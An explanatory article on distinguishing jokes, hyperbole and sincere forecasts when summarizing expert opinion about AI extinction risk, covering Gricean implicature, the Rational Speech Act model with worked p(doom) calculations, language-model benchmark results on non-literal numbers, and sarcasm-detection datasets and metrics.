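# How AI systems should handle hyperbole and jest when summarizing expert opinion

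## Non-literal statements and sincere forecasts

Journalists, reviewers and survey researchers have long summarized expert opinion, mostly from papers and questionnaires. Chatbots and AI search tools also draw on podcasts, stage interviews, blog posts and social media, where experts joke, exaggerate, bait opponents, court investors and campaign. A tool that reads all of this as plain prediction will attribute to experts opinions they do not hold, and AI products have already mistaken jokes for sincere statements. The problem is especially awkward when the question is whether AI endangers humanity, because some people who work on AI joke about the end of the world, some put a serious probability on it, and occasionally the same person does both.

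### Two remarks about the end of the world

In 2015 Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, ran the startup investor Y Combinator. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported that Altman, speaking about the AI market in an on-stage interview, said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies before then.

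Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger backed him on X, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) both report that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

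Most people would call Altman's remark a quip and Hubinger's a considered estimate. Taken literally, though, Altman's is gloomier, because "probably" and "most likely" put the chance above one half, while Hubinger committed himself only to more than one in ten. A tool that turned both remarks into numbers without accounting for how the speakers meant them would rank Altman as the greater pessimist.

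The vocabulary of Altman's sentence does not show that it is a joke either. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the probability of AI catastrophe at roughly 95 to 100 percent, so he could repeat the first half of the sentence word for word as a plain forecast. Altman himself used "probably" in earnest the same year, when he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. There the word qualifies a ranking of threats. He went on to name an engineered virus as an example of something more certain to happen, though unlikely to kill everyone, so the sentence does not give a probability that the world will end.

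Human readers have disagreed for more than a decade about Sam Altman's remark that AI will probably lead to the end of the world, but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quoted it for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and thought that Altman "didn't pull any punches". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* also took it as candour. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged it "at least partially in jest", while noting that Altman often voices real worry. In Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, Amanda Caswell argued that it "wasn't a forecast". Caswell was responding to a version that spreads online without its date or the part about great companies, which is the part that makes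 it sound like a joke.

### What the words mean and what the speaker means

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) distinguishes what a speaker *says*, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates*, or gets across by saying it. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is doing in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said that the friend hasn't been to prison, but is probably implicating that he is the sort of person who might steal.

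Grice also explained how a hearer works out what a speaker means from what they say. People in conversation normally cooperate by following rules that he called maxims. Two of these forbid saying what you believe to be false and saying what you lack adequate evidence for. Grice calls it flouting when a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the hearer cannot suspect a lie. The hearer then assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for something related that they could sensibly mean. In Grice's example, a man whose close friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the story. They know he cannot believe this, so the remark would be pointless unless he meant something else, most obviously the opposite.

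Another of Grice's examples fits Altman's line better. A man remarks of someone's wife, "She is probably deceiving him this evening." If his tone makes it clear that he has no evidence about this evening in particular, the hearer looks for a related claim that the speaker might have evidence for, such as that she often deceives her husband. Here "probably" does not report a probability, and a hearer who wrote down "more than 50%, tonight" would have misunderstood the speaker.

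Grice distinguished openly flouting a conversational maxim from quietly violating one, which is liable to mislead. This distinction helps sort the kinds of remarks a summarizer encounters.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere forecast | A statement the speaker believes about a future event, offered as a guide to how likely the event is | "I give that lab a 70% chance of releasing a new model by March" |
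| Non-literal statement | A statement whose intended meaning differs from the meaning of its words | "My laptop hates me" |
| Hyperbole | Deliberate exaggeration that expresses an attitude; the speaker does not expect anyone to believe it as stated | "I've read ten thousand papers on this since Monday" |
| Sarcasm | Saying something other than what one means, often the opposite, usually to mock; a form of irony | "Another chatbot, just what the world was missing" |
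| Satire | Invented or distorted reporting that mocks something real | A spoof news item about a chatbot that applies for its own research grant |
| Provocation | A claim that the speaker puts more strongly than they believe it, to get a reaction or start an argument | A panellist who finds a method overrated opens with "This whole field is a dead end" |
| Performative claim | A claim that a speaker makes mainly for its effect, such as signalling loyalty, selling or mobilizing | A founder promises investors human-level AI in two years because a rival has just promised it in three |
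| Expressive responding | Giving a survey answer one does not believe in order to show support or anger | A voter who thinks the economy is growing ticks "shrinking" to spite the president |

Speakers who use hyperbole, sarcasm or satire usually want the audience to notice that they aren't being literal. Provocations and performative claims are harder to catch, since the words may carry their ordinary meaning and the speaker may not want the audience to notice. (This sense of "performative" differs from J. L. Austin's, in which saying the words carries out the act, as with "I promise".) A sincere claim can also serve a purpose. Many people cast Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The motive is relevant, but it does not show that he disbelieved what he wrote. Axios pointed out that some of AI's most influential figures had given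 similar odds for years.

### Why text hides the difference

On Grice's account, a hearer works out an implicature from the words, the setting, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties share that knowledge. A quotation in a database keeps the words but often loses the rest. It also loses the speaker's tone, which matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Implicature* notes, speakers tend to mark figures of speech by intonation. A later version of the entry gives an example. A dispatcher in sunny Denver asks a truck driver, who is trying to cross the mountains in a blizzard, about the weather there. The driver answers, "The weather's lovely." The dispatcher will get the joke if he has heard about the blizzard, but if he has only the sentence, he will write down that the weather is lovely.

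Internet users call the written form of this problem Poe's law. In August 2005, during an argument about evolution on a Christian web forum, one member remarked that it was a good thing another had added a winking smiley, since people might otherwise think the comment serious. A user named Nathan Poe replied with a rule he named after himself. According to Know Your Meme's *Poe's Law*, he wrote that unless a parody of a creationist included a winking smiley "or other blatant display of humor", someone would mistake it for the real thing. More than two decades earlier, advice to users of online discussion groups had already told them to mark satire with a symbol, however obvious it seemed to them. Wiktionary's *Poe's law* gives the modern form, which covers sincere extremism and parodies of extremism in general.

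Poe's law is a forum adage that nobody derived from data. Read strictly, it is fairly weak, because it requires only that *someone* will be fooled. But the person fooled need not be naive. *Poe's Law*, an entry in The Skeptic's Dictionary, a reference work on strange beliefs and deceptions, describes how the dictionary's writer was once hoaxed by his own editor with a link to a supposed creationist science fair.

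The adage works because real creationists hold views that look like parody to outsiders, and so do some people in the debate about AI risk. According to the encyclopedia, an important clue that a remark is figurative is that it is obviously false. Anyone who can see the snow knows that the driver's remark is false, but some serious people believe that "AI will probably end the world." Sincere estimates run from 0 to above 99 percent, so a summarizer cannot assume a claim is a joke just because it is extreme.

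Speakers can help prevent misreadings. Grice observed that a speaker may cancel an implicature by adding a clause, and Hubinger's "really do earnestly believe" similarly discourages readers from looking for a milder meaning.

### What makes a remark usable as a forecast

Before comparing two people's remarks, a summarizer needs to determine not only whether each speaker was sincere, but also which event they had in mind, over what time span, with what probability, and under what conditions, if any.

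Hubinger's remark is fairly complete as a forecast. He gave an event (human extinction), a period (a decade) and a probability, and attached no condition. But "over 10%" is only a lower bound, so a summarizer has to guess how much higher his estimate is. Other sincere remarks have gaps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, without defining that event or giving a date. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without better means of aligning it, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He stated a clear condition and a fairly clear event but gave no number. Altman's quip refers to "the end of the world", gives no date and expresses the probability in words, and its sincerity is doubtful.

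Reporters can lose details of a forecast even when the speaker is sincere. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, has given odds of 10 to 20 percent. Axios reports these as the odds that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg's article reports them as the odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe", which could be much less severe than extinction.

A remark that isn't a sincere forecast may still reveal the speaker's attitude. In the interview that produced the quip, Weinberger reported, Altman also suggested that the president should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and he mentioned his own recent investment in a company doing such work. Together with the blog post, this makes it likely that he was worried about AI but did not mean the probability literally. Hyperbole often expresses an attitude rather than an estimate, and that attitude can be scorn as well as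 fear. Someone who puts the risk at "absolutely zero" may mean only that the people who worry about it are silly. A summary that omits the number should still be able to report the attitude.

### P(doom)

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The term borrows the notation P(X), which in probability theory means the probability of X. According to the Cosmos Institute, it began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community whose members like to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs. In a 2009 forum comment, one of the early uses, a skeptic asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and whether they wanted attention. The term spread widely in 2023, when AI researchers signed public warnings about the technology.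 By June 2025, *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* (Crouse, 2025) described it as something people had "once considered a dark joke". Reporters now ask executives for their number in interviews, and public lists collect dozens of answers.

Speakers still differ on the event and the time span they mean. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defines doom narrowly as superintelligent AI destroying humanity, while Crouse includes any species-wide catastrophe from advanced AI. Isaac King's 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists further possibilities: death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, or death soon after human-level AI or superintelligence arrives, if it does. A commenter on the essay gave the example of Alice and Bob, who both think humanity will very probably lose control of its future to AI and are not much worried about extinction.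 Alice answers 90% because she counts the loss of control as doom, and Bob answers 5% because he does not, even though they expect the same outcome.

King also complained that many people quote a high p(doom) to show which group they belong to or to start a conversation. A reader can't tell these answers from sincere ones by the number alone.

The Cosmos Institute essay objects that a p(doom) measures how strongly a person believes something, and that no evidence can show the figure to be wrong because extinction has no past cases to count. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know the actual risk, but less so for someone reporting sincere beliefs, as long as the report presents the figure as a belief. "Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent" is accurate, but "The risk is 10 to 20 percent" is a different claim, and the essay's author suspects that television viewers hear the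 second.

### From remark to summary

A tool that summarizes expert opinion, whether or not its designers separate the stages, has five things to do.

1. *Collect* the remarks, ideally with their date, setting and surrounding sentences.
2. *Interpret* each one: work out what the speaker meant, and whether the speaker believed it.
3. *Convert* the sincere forecasts into comparable numbers. Sometimes this means *odds*, which are a probability divided by its complement, so that 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.
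4. *Pool* the numbers, that is, combine several people's probabilities into one.
5. *Report* the result to the reader.

Readers can misinterpret a statement in two opposite ways. *Literal misreading* is reporting a non-literal statement as a sincere claim, such as citing Altman's quip as his forecast. *False dismissal* is treating a sincere claim as a joke or an exaggeration. A reader would make this mistake by dismissing Hubinger's post as banter from a community that likes dark humour.

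Taking a joke literally or dismissing a sincere forecast as a joke can change the final number a great deal. Suppose that four experts each put some risk at 5%, and a fifth says on a podcast, "Oh, 90%, we're all toast." The plain average is (4 × 5 + 90) / 5 = 22% if the tool counts the fifth remark and 5% if it doesn't. The 22% is wrong if the fifth expert was joking, and the 5% is wrong if the expert was serious, but the transcript may be identical in both cases. Discarding every extreme figure doesn't solve the problem, because it would also remove sincere extreme forecasts such as Yudkowsky's.

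## How listeners work out what an exaggeration means

A listener who hears "Oh, 90%, we're all toast" can estimate how likely it is that the speaker believes 90%, and how likely that the speaker believes something milder, and split their confidence between the possibilities. This is better than recording 90% or ignoring the remark. Grice explained why a hearer looks past a plainly false sentence, but he gave no way to calculate which meaning to settle on, or how firmly. Cognitive scientists have since built models that do this calculation, and their work on exaggerated numbers began with the price of kettles.

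### The Rational Speech Act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the *Rational Speech Act* (RSA) framework in 2012. It treats understanding a remark as working out why someone would have chosen those words, and it uses three idealized characters. A *literal listener* takes every sentence at face value. A *speaker* chooses words by predicting what the literal listener would conclude from them. A *pragmatic listener* hears the words and infers the beliefs that would have led such a speaker to choose them.

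Basic RSA can't handle exaggeration. Suppose a diner waited an hour for a table and wants a friend to know that. A literal listener who hears "It took a million years" will never conclude that the wait was an hour. So the speaker never says it, and the pragmatic listener, reasoning backwards, gives "an hour" a probability of zero. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) proved in *(RSA)^2* that the basic model gives zero probability to any meaning that the literal words rule out.

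Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, avoided this problem with two changes. They gave each remark about a price a meaning with two parts, the price itself and the speaker's *affect*, or whether the speaker thinks the price is too high. They also let the speaker care about conveying only one of the two. A man who wants a friend to know that he overpaid for a kettle, and doesn't mind whether the friend learns the exact price, can say that it cost $10,000. A literal listener would believe the false price and infer from it that the man thinks he paid too much, which is all he wanted to convey.

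In symbols, let *s* be the true price, *a* the attitude (1 if the speaker thinks the price too high, 0 if not), *u* the price the speaker states and *g* the speaker's goal. The literal listener is

L₀(s, a | u) = P(a | s) if s = u, and 0 otherwise.

This listener believes the stated price, then uses general knowledge to judge how likely a buyer is to resent paying that much. The speaker is

S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ L₀(g(s, a) | u) × e^(−C(u)).

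Here g(s, a) is the part of the meaning that the speaker cares about: the price, the attitude or both. The speaker favours a statement in proportion to the chance that it would lead the literal listener to the right conclusion about that part. C(u) is the effort of saying it, which lowers the chance of awkward statements. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one works out the value for every statement the speaker could have made, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Finally, the pragmatic listener is

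L₁(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ P(g) × S₁(u | s, a, g),

where Σ adds up the terms for all the possible goals. P(s) is the *prior*, the probability that the listener gave to each price before hearing anything. The listener multiplies it by the chance that such a price would provoke such an attitude, and then by the chance that a speaker with both in mind would have said *u*. This is Bayes' rule, with the speaker's choice of words as the evidence.

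### Kettles, watches and laptops

To test the model, Kao and colleagues first measured the priors by asking 30 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, how likely someone was to pay each of ten prices, from $50 to $10,001, for an electric kettle, a watch and a laptop. Another 30 people rated how likely a buyer would be to find each price excessive. Neither group saw anything a buyer had said.

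Then 120 other people read short scenes in which a friend asks a buyer whether the item was expensive, and the buyer answers, "It cost 1,000 dollars," or gives some other figure. The participants rated how likely each possible price was to be the real one. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.968 with the model's predictions, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Kao and colleagues tuned two settings to the data, one for the extra effort of saying an unrounded number and one for people's reluctance to use the ends of a rating slider, but the priors came from separate participants.

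People treated a figure as an exaggeration more often when it was an unlikely price for the item, so "1,000 dollars" sounded more hyperbolic for a kettle than for a laptop. When the model no longer allowed for speakers having goals other than stating the price, it interpreted every price literally, even though it still included people's resentment of high prices. When a flat prior, which made every price equally likely, replaced the measured ones, the model interpreted prices the same way for kettles and laptops.

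In a further experiment, 160 people learned both an item's real price and the price the buyer claimed. They thought it more likely that the buyer found the item too expensive when the buyer exaggerated the price than when the buyer reported the same real price accurately. Participants therefore learned something about the buyer's attitude from the exaggeration that they did not learn from the price alone, and a summary can keep that information. The model predicted these ratings less closely, with a correlation of 0.775, but the ratings were noisy, since those from two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.833.

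The scenes in the main experiment were invented, so the kettle had no true price. The 0.968 therefore measures how well the model predicts readers, not whether the readers were right. The same limit applies to every later test that scores a language model by how closely it matches human readings.

The data can also be explained without emotion. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues replaced the speaker's motives with a list of figures of speech (literal, hyperbole, understatement and rounding) for the listener to consider. Their version came almost as close to the human price readings, with an average error of 0.047 against 0.044 for the original. It did worse partly because they made all four figures of speech equally likely whatever the remark. A buyer who says that a kettle cost $51 almost certainly means $51, but their listener gave substantial probability to understatement.

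### Round and sharp numbers

Kao and colleagues also modelled a milder kind of looseness. Someone who says they waited 30 minutes probably means about 30, whereas 32 probably means exactly 32. Linguists call this the *pragmatic halo* of round numbers. In the model, it arises because a sharp number such as 1,001 takes more effort to say than 1,000, so a speaker who makes that effort must care about precision. Participants also leaned more towards the exact reading for sharp numbers than for round ones.

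Precision also changes what people think of the speaker. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 371 people judged speakers who said, for example, that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". They rated the precise speakers as more competent, knowledgeable, well prepared and helpful, but also as more pedantic. The difference in competence ratings was larger when the speaker was talking to an insurance agent than when answering a friend's casual question.

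For forecasts, this suggests reading "10%" as "around one in ten", and "12%" as a hint that the speaker has worked something out or wants to appear to have done so. The rule doesn't carry over neatly from prices to percentages, though. By Kao and colleagues' definition, "99%" is a sharp number because it isn't a multiple of ten, yet people often say it when they just mean "almost certainly".

### A worked example: "99%"

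Suppose that an AI researcher on a podcast says the chance of an AI catastrophe is "99%". To keep the arithmetic short, assume the researcher believes the chance is either 1, 10, 50 or 99%. All the numbers are invented. The listener's priors for those beliefs are 0.30, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05, and the chances that someone with each belief is alarmed are 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The researcher is equally likely to want to convey the actual estimate or to show alarm. The four possible statements ("1%", "10%", "50%" and "99%") take equal effort to say.

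A speaker who wants to give the number says "99%" only if they believe 99%, and then always.

An alarmed speaker who wants to show it picks each figure in proportion to how likely the literal listener would be to think them alarmed on hearing it. For the four figures, those chances add up to 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.6, so this speaker says "99%" with probability 1.0 / 2.6 = 0.385, whatever they privately believe. A calm speaker never says "99%" to show calm, because the literal listener thinks everyone who believes 99% is alarmed.

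The listener now multiplies. Both goals have a probability of one half, which cancels out, so the table omits it.

| Real belief | Prior | Chance of alarm | Weight if giving the number | Weight if showing alarm | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.012 | 0.012 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 × 0.6 × 0.385 = 0.092 | 0.092 | 36% |
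| 50% | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.087 | 0.087 | 33% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.05 × 1.0 × 0.385 = 0.019 | 0.069 | 27% |

The totals add up to 0.260, and 0.069 / 0.260 is about 27%, so the listener thinks the researcher probably doesn't believe the figure. But the listener is now certain that the researcher is alarmed, up from 54.5% before the remark.

The same words could instead come from someone who has argued for years that catastrophe is the likely outcome. If the listener's priors for 1, 10, 50 and 99% are then 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50, and nothing else changes, the weights for the first three become 0.002, 0.035 and 0.104. The weight for 99% is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.385 = 0.692. The total is 0.833, so the probability of the literal reading is 0.692 / 0.833, or about 83%.

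The remark is evidence of similar strength in both cases. It multiplies the odds that the speaker believes 99% by about seven for the unknown researcher and about five for the long-standing pessimist. The listener's conclusions differ mainly because the listener already thought the pessimist much more likely to believe 99%. A summarizing tool that always trusts or always discards a "99%" will therefore be wrong about one of these speakers.

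The size of the number also matters. If the unknown researcher had said "50%", the same calculation would give the literal reading a probability of 70%, because the listener already considered 50% a fairly plausible belief. The kettle and laptop examples follow the same pattern.

The speaker's likely goal also affects how a listener interprets an exaggeration. In Kao and colleagues' scenes, the friend asks, "Was it expensive?", which practically invites the buyer to express an attitude. An interviewer who asks "What is your p(doom)?" is asking for a number. If the setting makes the listener 90% sure, instead of 50%, that the unknown researcher wants to give the number, the probability of the literal reading rises from 27% to 71%. This is a good reason for a tool to store the question along with the answer.

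### Language models and the kettle

Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, tested three 2024 language models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on the price scenes. They kept the wording close to the original, asked each model for the probability of each price, and averaged the answers over ten runs of each question. Without further guidance, the answers correlated with the human readings at only 0.37 for Gemini, 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.53 for Claude. The models generally took prices too literally. Only Claude became steadily more likely to infer hyperbole as the stated price rose.

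People tend to read sharp numbers such as "$51" as exact, but the models strongly favoured the exact reading for round numbers, so they judged "$50" more likely than "$51" to be meant exactly. The models also did badly at judging buyers' attitudes. Claude thought buyers who stated the true price were more likely to find it excessive than buyers who exaggerated it, whereas people thought the opposite.

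The models had background knowledge about kettle prices and buyers' reactions to them but failed to use it when they interpreted a remark. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked them, with no remark to interpret, how likely each price was and how likely a buyer would be to resent it. The models' price estimates correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, and their resentment estimates at 0.78 to 0.97. When the researchers put these estimates into the RSA formulas, the resulting interpretations correlated with people's at above 0.9.

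Spelling out the reasoning in the prompt helped. The researchers added a worked example about a buyer who says a toaster cost $1,000. It included two considerations from the RSA model, which were what the speaker might be trying to convey and what toasters usually cost. They also tested each consideration separately. In a more elaborate version, they asked for the priors and the speaker's likely choices one at a time, then combined the answers with the RSA formulas. The table shows how closely each method's results correlated with human readings.

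| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example about speaker's goals | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example about usual prices | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Example about both | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Separate estimates, combined by RSA formulas | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Reminding the models of usual prices helped more than reminding them of goals or of both. I expect some of that gain is imitation, since the toaster example includes the conclusion that the buyer was exaggerating, which a model could copy without following the reasoning.

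### Newer models

Those results are for models that are now two years old. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran the price experiment on models released up to April 2026, as part of a collection of 258 studies of human judgment. On the price scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.39. That is a correlation of about 0.62, well above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.37, though the comparison is rough because the two teams computed agreement differently. Thirty new human participants reached an R² of 0.79 with the original ones, so the newer model still agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

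One scene shows how people and models differ. Fred buys a laptop, and when a friend asks whether it was expensive, he says, "It cost $51." The 66 human participants put only about 19% of their probability on $51 and spread the rest over prices up to about $1,000. Gemini put 100% on $51 in all ten runs, and GPT-5.2 averaged about 80%. Claude Opus 4.7 put 90 to 95% on $51 in five runs and rated every price the same in the other five. Wu and colleagues chose this scene because the gap was large, so it isn't typical. The people also may not have been right. Fred may have found a bargain, and people who avoid the ends of a slider will scatter probability over prices they don't take seriously.

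Results are similar on tests that have a correct answer. The best models now recognize most irony in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 95 to 97% on *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a benchmark of implied meaning in English and Chinese. But on longer conversations, literal readings made up a larger share of the eight tested models' mistakes than of people's. Asking a model to reason about the speaker's state of mind before answering lowered that share, while simply asking it to think step by step raised it slightly.

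So more reasoning doesn't reliably produce a better reading. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only how long a model reasoned before answering, and tested everyday inferences such as the one from "some students passed" to "not all of them did". In 30 of 40 open models, and in GPT-5, longer reasoning made the models drop this inference for "some", for "or" ("not both") or for both words. GPT-5 gave the everyday reading of "some" 21 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. When the researchers cut a model's reasoning short, they typically found that it had favoured the everyday reading at first and abandoned it later. Two DeepSeek models showed the opposite effect, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one answer format but not in another.

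Thinking had a different effect on figurative language. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, by about 11 points on a test of figures of speech, and other sizes of the same model also improved. A plausible reason is that the meaning of a figure of speech depends on context, which a model can consider when it thinks for longer, whereas thinking about "some" can lead it to notice that the word is literally compatible with "all". Summarizers encounter both kinds of sentence, and a summary of "Some of my colleagues expect a disaster" should not leave open whether all of them do.

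Language models can also read phrases too figuratively. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the models that most favoured figurative readings of ambiguous idioms did worse when a phrase was meant literally. GPT-5.2 got 53% of the literal uses right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 51%, while the older and weaker Mixtral got 64%. Idioms are stock phrases with a familiar second meaning, and exaggerated forecasts usually aren't, so these results don't predict how the same models would treat "99%". They do show the need to check which way a given model leans before correcting for literal-mindedness.

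Having a model consider whether a speaker is being ironic can reduce literal misreadings but increase false dismissals. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues combined their version of RSA with two small open models and had them consider this question explicitly. On ironic remarks, the probability of the correct reading rose from 0.48 to above 0.8. On sincere remarks, it fell from 0.95 to 0.77 in the version that did best overall, because the model thought sincere speakers were being literal only 55% of the time. When the researchers removed the listener's prior, the pragmatic listener's probability for the correct reading fell by about 40% or more. They concluded that most of that listener's improvement had come from the prior rather than from reasoning about the speaker.

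Prompting a model to consider what a speaker might know and want seems to help most when the model exaggerates the effects found in people's judgments. Mühlenbernd asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge speakers who said "$500" or "about $500". All three got the direction of the human effects right, but Gemini severely exaggerated their size. Adding the prompt about the speaker cut the average error in effect size from 1.48 to 0.85 for Gemini and from 0.54 to 0.31 for Claude. It made no real difference to GPT-4o-mini, which was already fairly close to the human results.

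### The problem of the listener's own prior

These results depend heavily on the listener's prior, and kettles are an easy case because people know roughly what one costs. A group of 30 strangers can give a usable estimate, and someone who doubts it can look in a shop. There is no comparable common knowledge about the risk from AI, so two reasonable listeners can start from different priors, hear the same sentence, and reach different conclusions about what the speaker believes.

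The prior in the worked example is also easy to get wrong, because it is about what the speaker believes, not about the world. A listener may be confident that the risk of catastrophe is below 1% and still know that some researchers put it at 99%. But people who find a view absurd tend to underestimate how many others hold it, and so to mistake a sincere statement of it for hyperbole.

Suppose the listener thinks only one researcher in a hundred believes 99%, instead of one in twenty, and keeps the other three beliefs in the same proportions. After hearing "99%", they give the literal reading a probability of only 6.5%. If they had started at zero, no remark could have raised it above zero, because zero times anything is zero. A pessimistic listener makes the opposite mistake if they assume that everyone in the field privately agrees with them. Using priors of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 for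 every speaker, they will put 83% on the literal reading of a quip.

This error can reinforce itself in a tool that reads thousands of remarks. If ten researchers say 99% and all sincerely believe it, a tool using the original priors gives each a 27% chance of meaning it, so it expects 2.7 of the ten to believe it. With the more sceptical prior, it expects fewer than one. If the tool then uses its own readings as data on what researchers believe, those readings will appear to confirm that almost nobody holds such a view.

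A better prior would come from what the speaker has said and done on other occasions. Without such a record, a tool can at least repeat the calculation with several priors. For the unknown researcher, priors of 1, 5 and 50% give the literal reading a probability of 6.5, 27 and 83% respectively, though the 50% case also uses the pessimist's other priors. That range is too wide for the words alone to settle whether the remark is a forecast.

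Two assumptions about the speaker also limit the model. One is that a speaker can have only two attitudes, so a buyer either thinks the kettle is too expensive or doesn't. Altman's line about the end of the world and the great companies expresses worry and amusement at once, and possibly some salesmanship. A listener who can choose only between "alarmed" and "calm" will miss most of that.

The other assumption is that the speaker wants to be understood. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* distinguishes honest hyperbole, in which a literally false statement helps to convey something true, from dishonest hyperbole, in which what the speaker emphasizes need not be true. When English speakers ranked the uses of hyperbole, "to clarify" came first and "to emphasize" second. The buyer with the $10,000 kettle is honest in this sense because he does think he overpaid. A speaker who feigns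 alarm to win an argument or raise money would use the same words as one who is alarmed. The pragmatic listener in the worked example, who is certain that anyone who says "99%" is alarmed, would then be wrong about the attitude too.

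## Detecting sarcasm and satire in text

The Rational Speech Act model needs a prior for each speaker, and a tool that reads thousands of remarks often doesn't have one. Researchers have usually tried to detect sarcasm more directly, by collecting texts, labeling each one as sarcastic or sincere, and training a program, known as a *detector* or classifier, to predict the labels of texts it hasn't seen. More recently, they have skipped the training and asked a language model. In both cases someone has to supply the correct labels, and a detector's measured performance depends heavily on who does.

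### Who decides what was sarcastic

The easiest sarcasm labels to collect are the markers that writers add themselves. Researchers gather tweets with the hashtag #sarcasm, or Reddit comments that end in "/s", which also marks sarcasm, and treat posts without a marker as sincere. One such Reddit dataset has more than 150,000 comments.

Oprea and Magdy (2019) describe several problems with hashtag labels in *iSarcasm*. The post "#sarcasm annoys me!" is about sarcasm but isn't sarcastic. Many sarcastic posts have no hashtag, so the data labeled sincere includes some of them. Writers may also add a hashtag only when readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm, in which case the detector learns only that kind.

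Another option is to ask readers, but they can only report how a post strikes them. Oprea and Magdy examined a dataset of tweets with and without sarcasm hashtags, which people had labelled after the hashtags were removed. Of the 831 surviving tweets that had originally carried a hashtag, readers had labelled 486, or 58%, as not sarcastic. Labels also vary with nationality. Indian linguists who relabelled tweets from this dataset disagreed with the earlier American labellers more often than people of the same nationality disagreed with each other.

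Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to send in one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones that they had already posted. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and reworded it to convey the same message sincerely. After quality checks, the dataset had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 sincere ones. None contained #sarcasm or the similar hashtags that earlier researchers had searched for. A linguist classed 64 of the sarcastic tweets as overstatements. In one of these, a user said that the worst part of quitting cigarettes was running into old schoolmates at a vape shop. The user's explanation was that many other things about quitting are harder.

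A tool that reports expert opinion has to work out what the expert meant, so the relevant labels are those given by the writers themselves. Oprea and Magdy collected such labels, but to make sure that people sent in their own tweets, they excluded verified accounts and accounts with more than 30,000 followers. Their dataset therefore leaves out the well-known people whom AI tools are most likely to quote.

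### Precision, recall and F1

To measure how well readers understand what authors meant, Oprea and Magdy took 459 of the tweets, had three people label each one, and used the majority label.

| | Readers thought it sarcastic | Readers thought it sincere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant it sincerely | 50 | 322 |

The 26 in the top row are literal misreadings, and the 50 below are false dismissals. Researchers usually summarize such a table with three numbers. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that really are sarcastic, here 61 / (61 + 50) = 0.55. *Recall* is the share of sarcastic texts that get a flag, here 61 / (61 + 26) = 0.70. *F1* combines the two:

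F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The readers' F1 score is 0.616. F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't get a high score by flagging everything or only the most blatant case.

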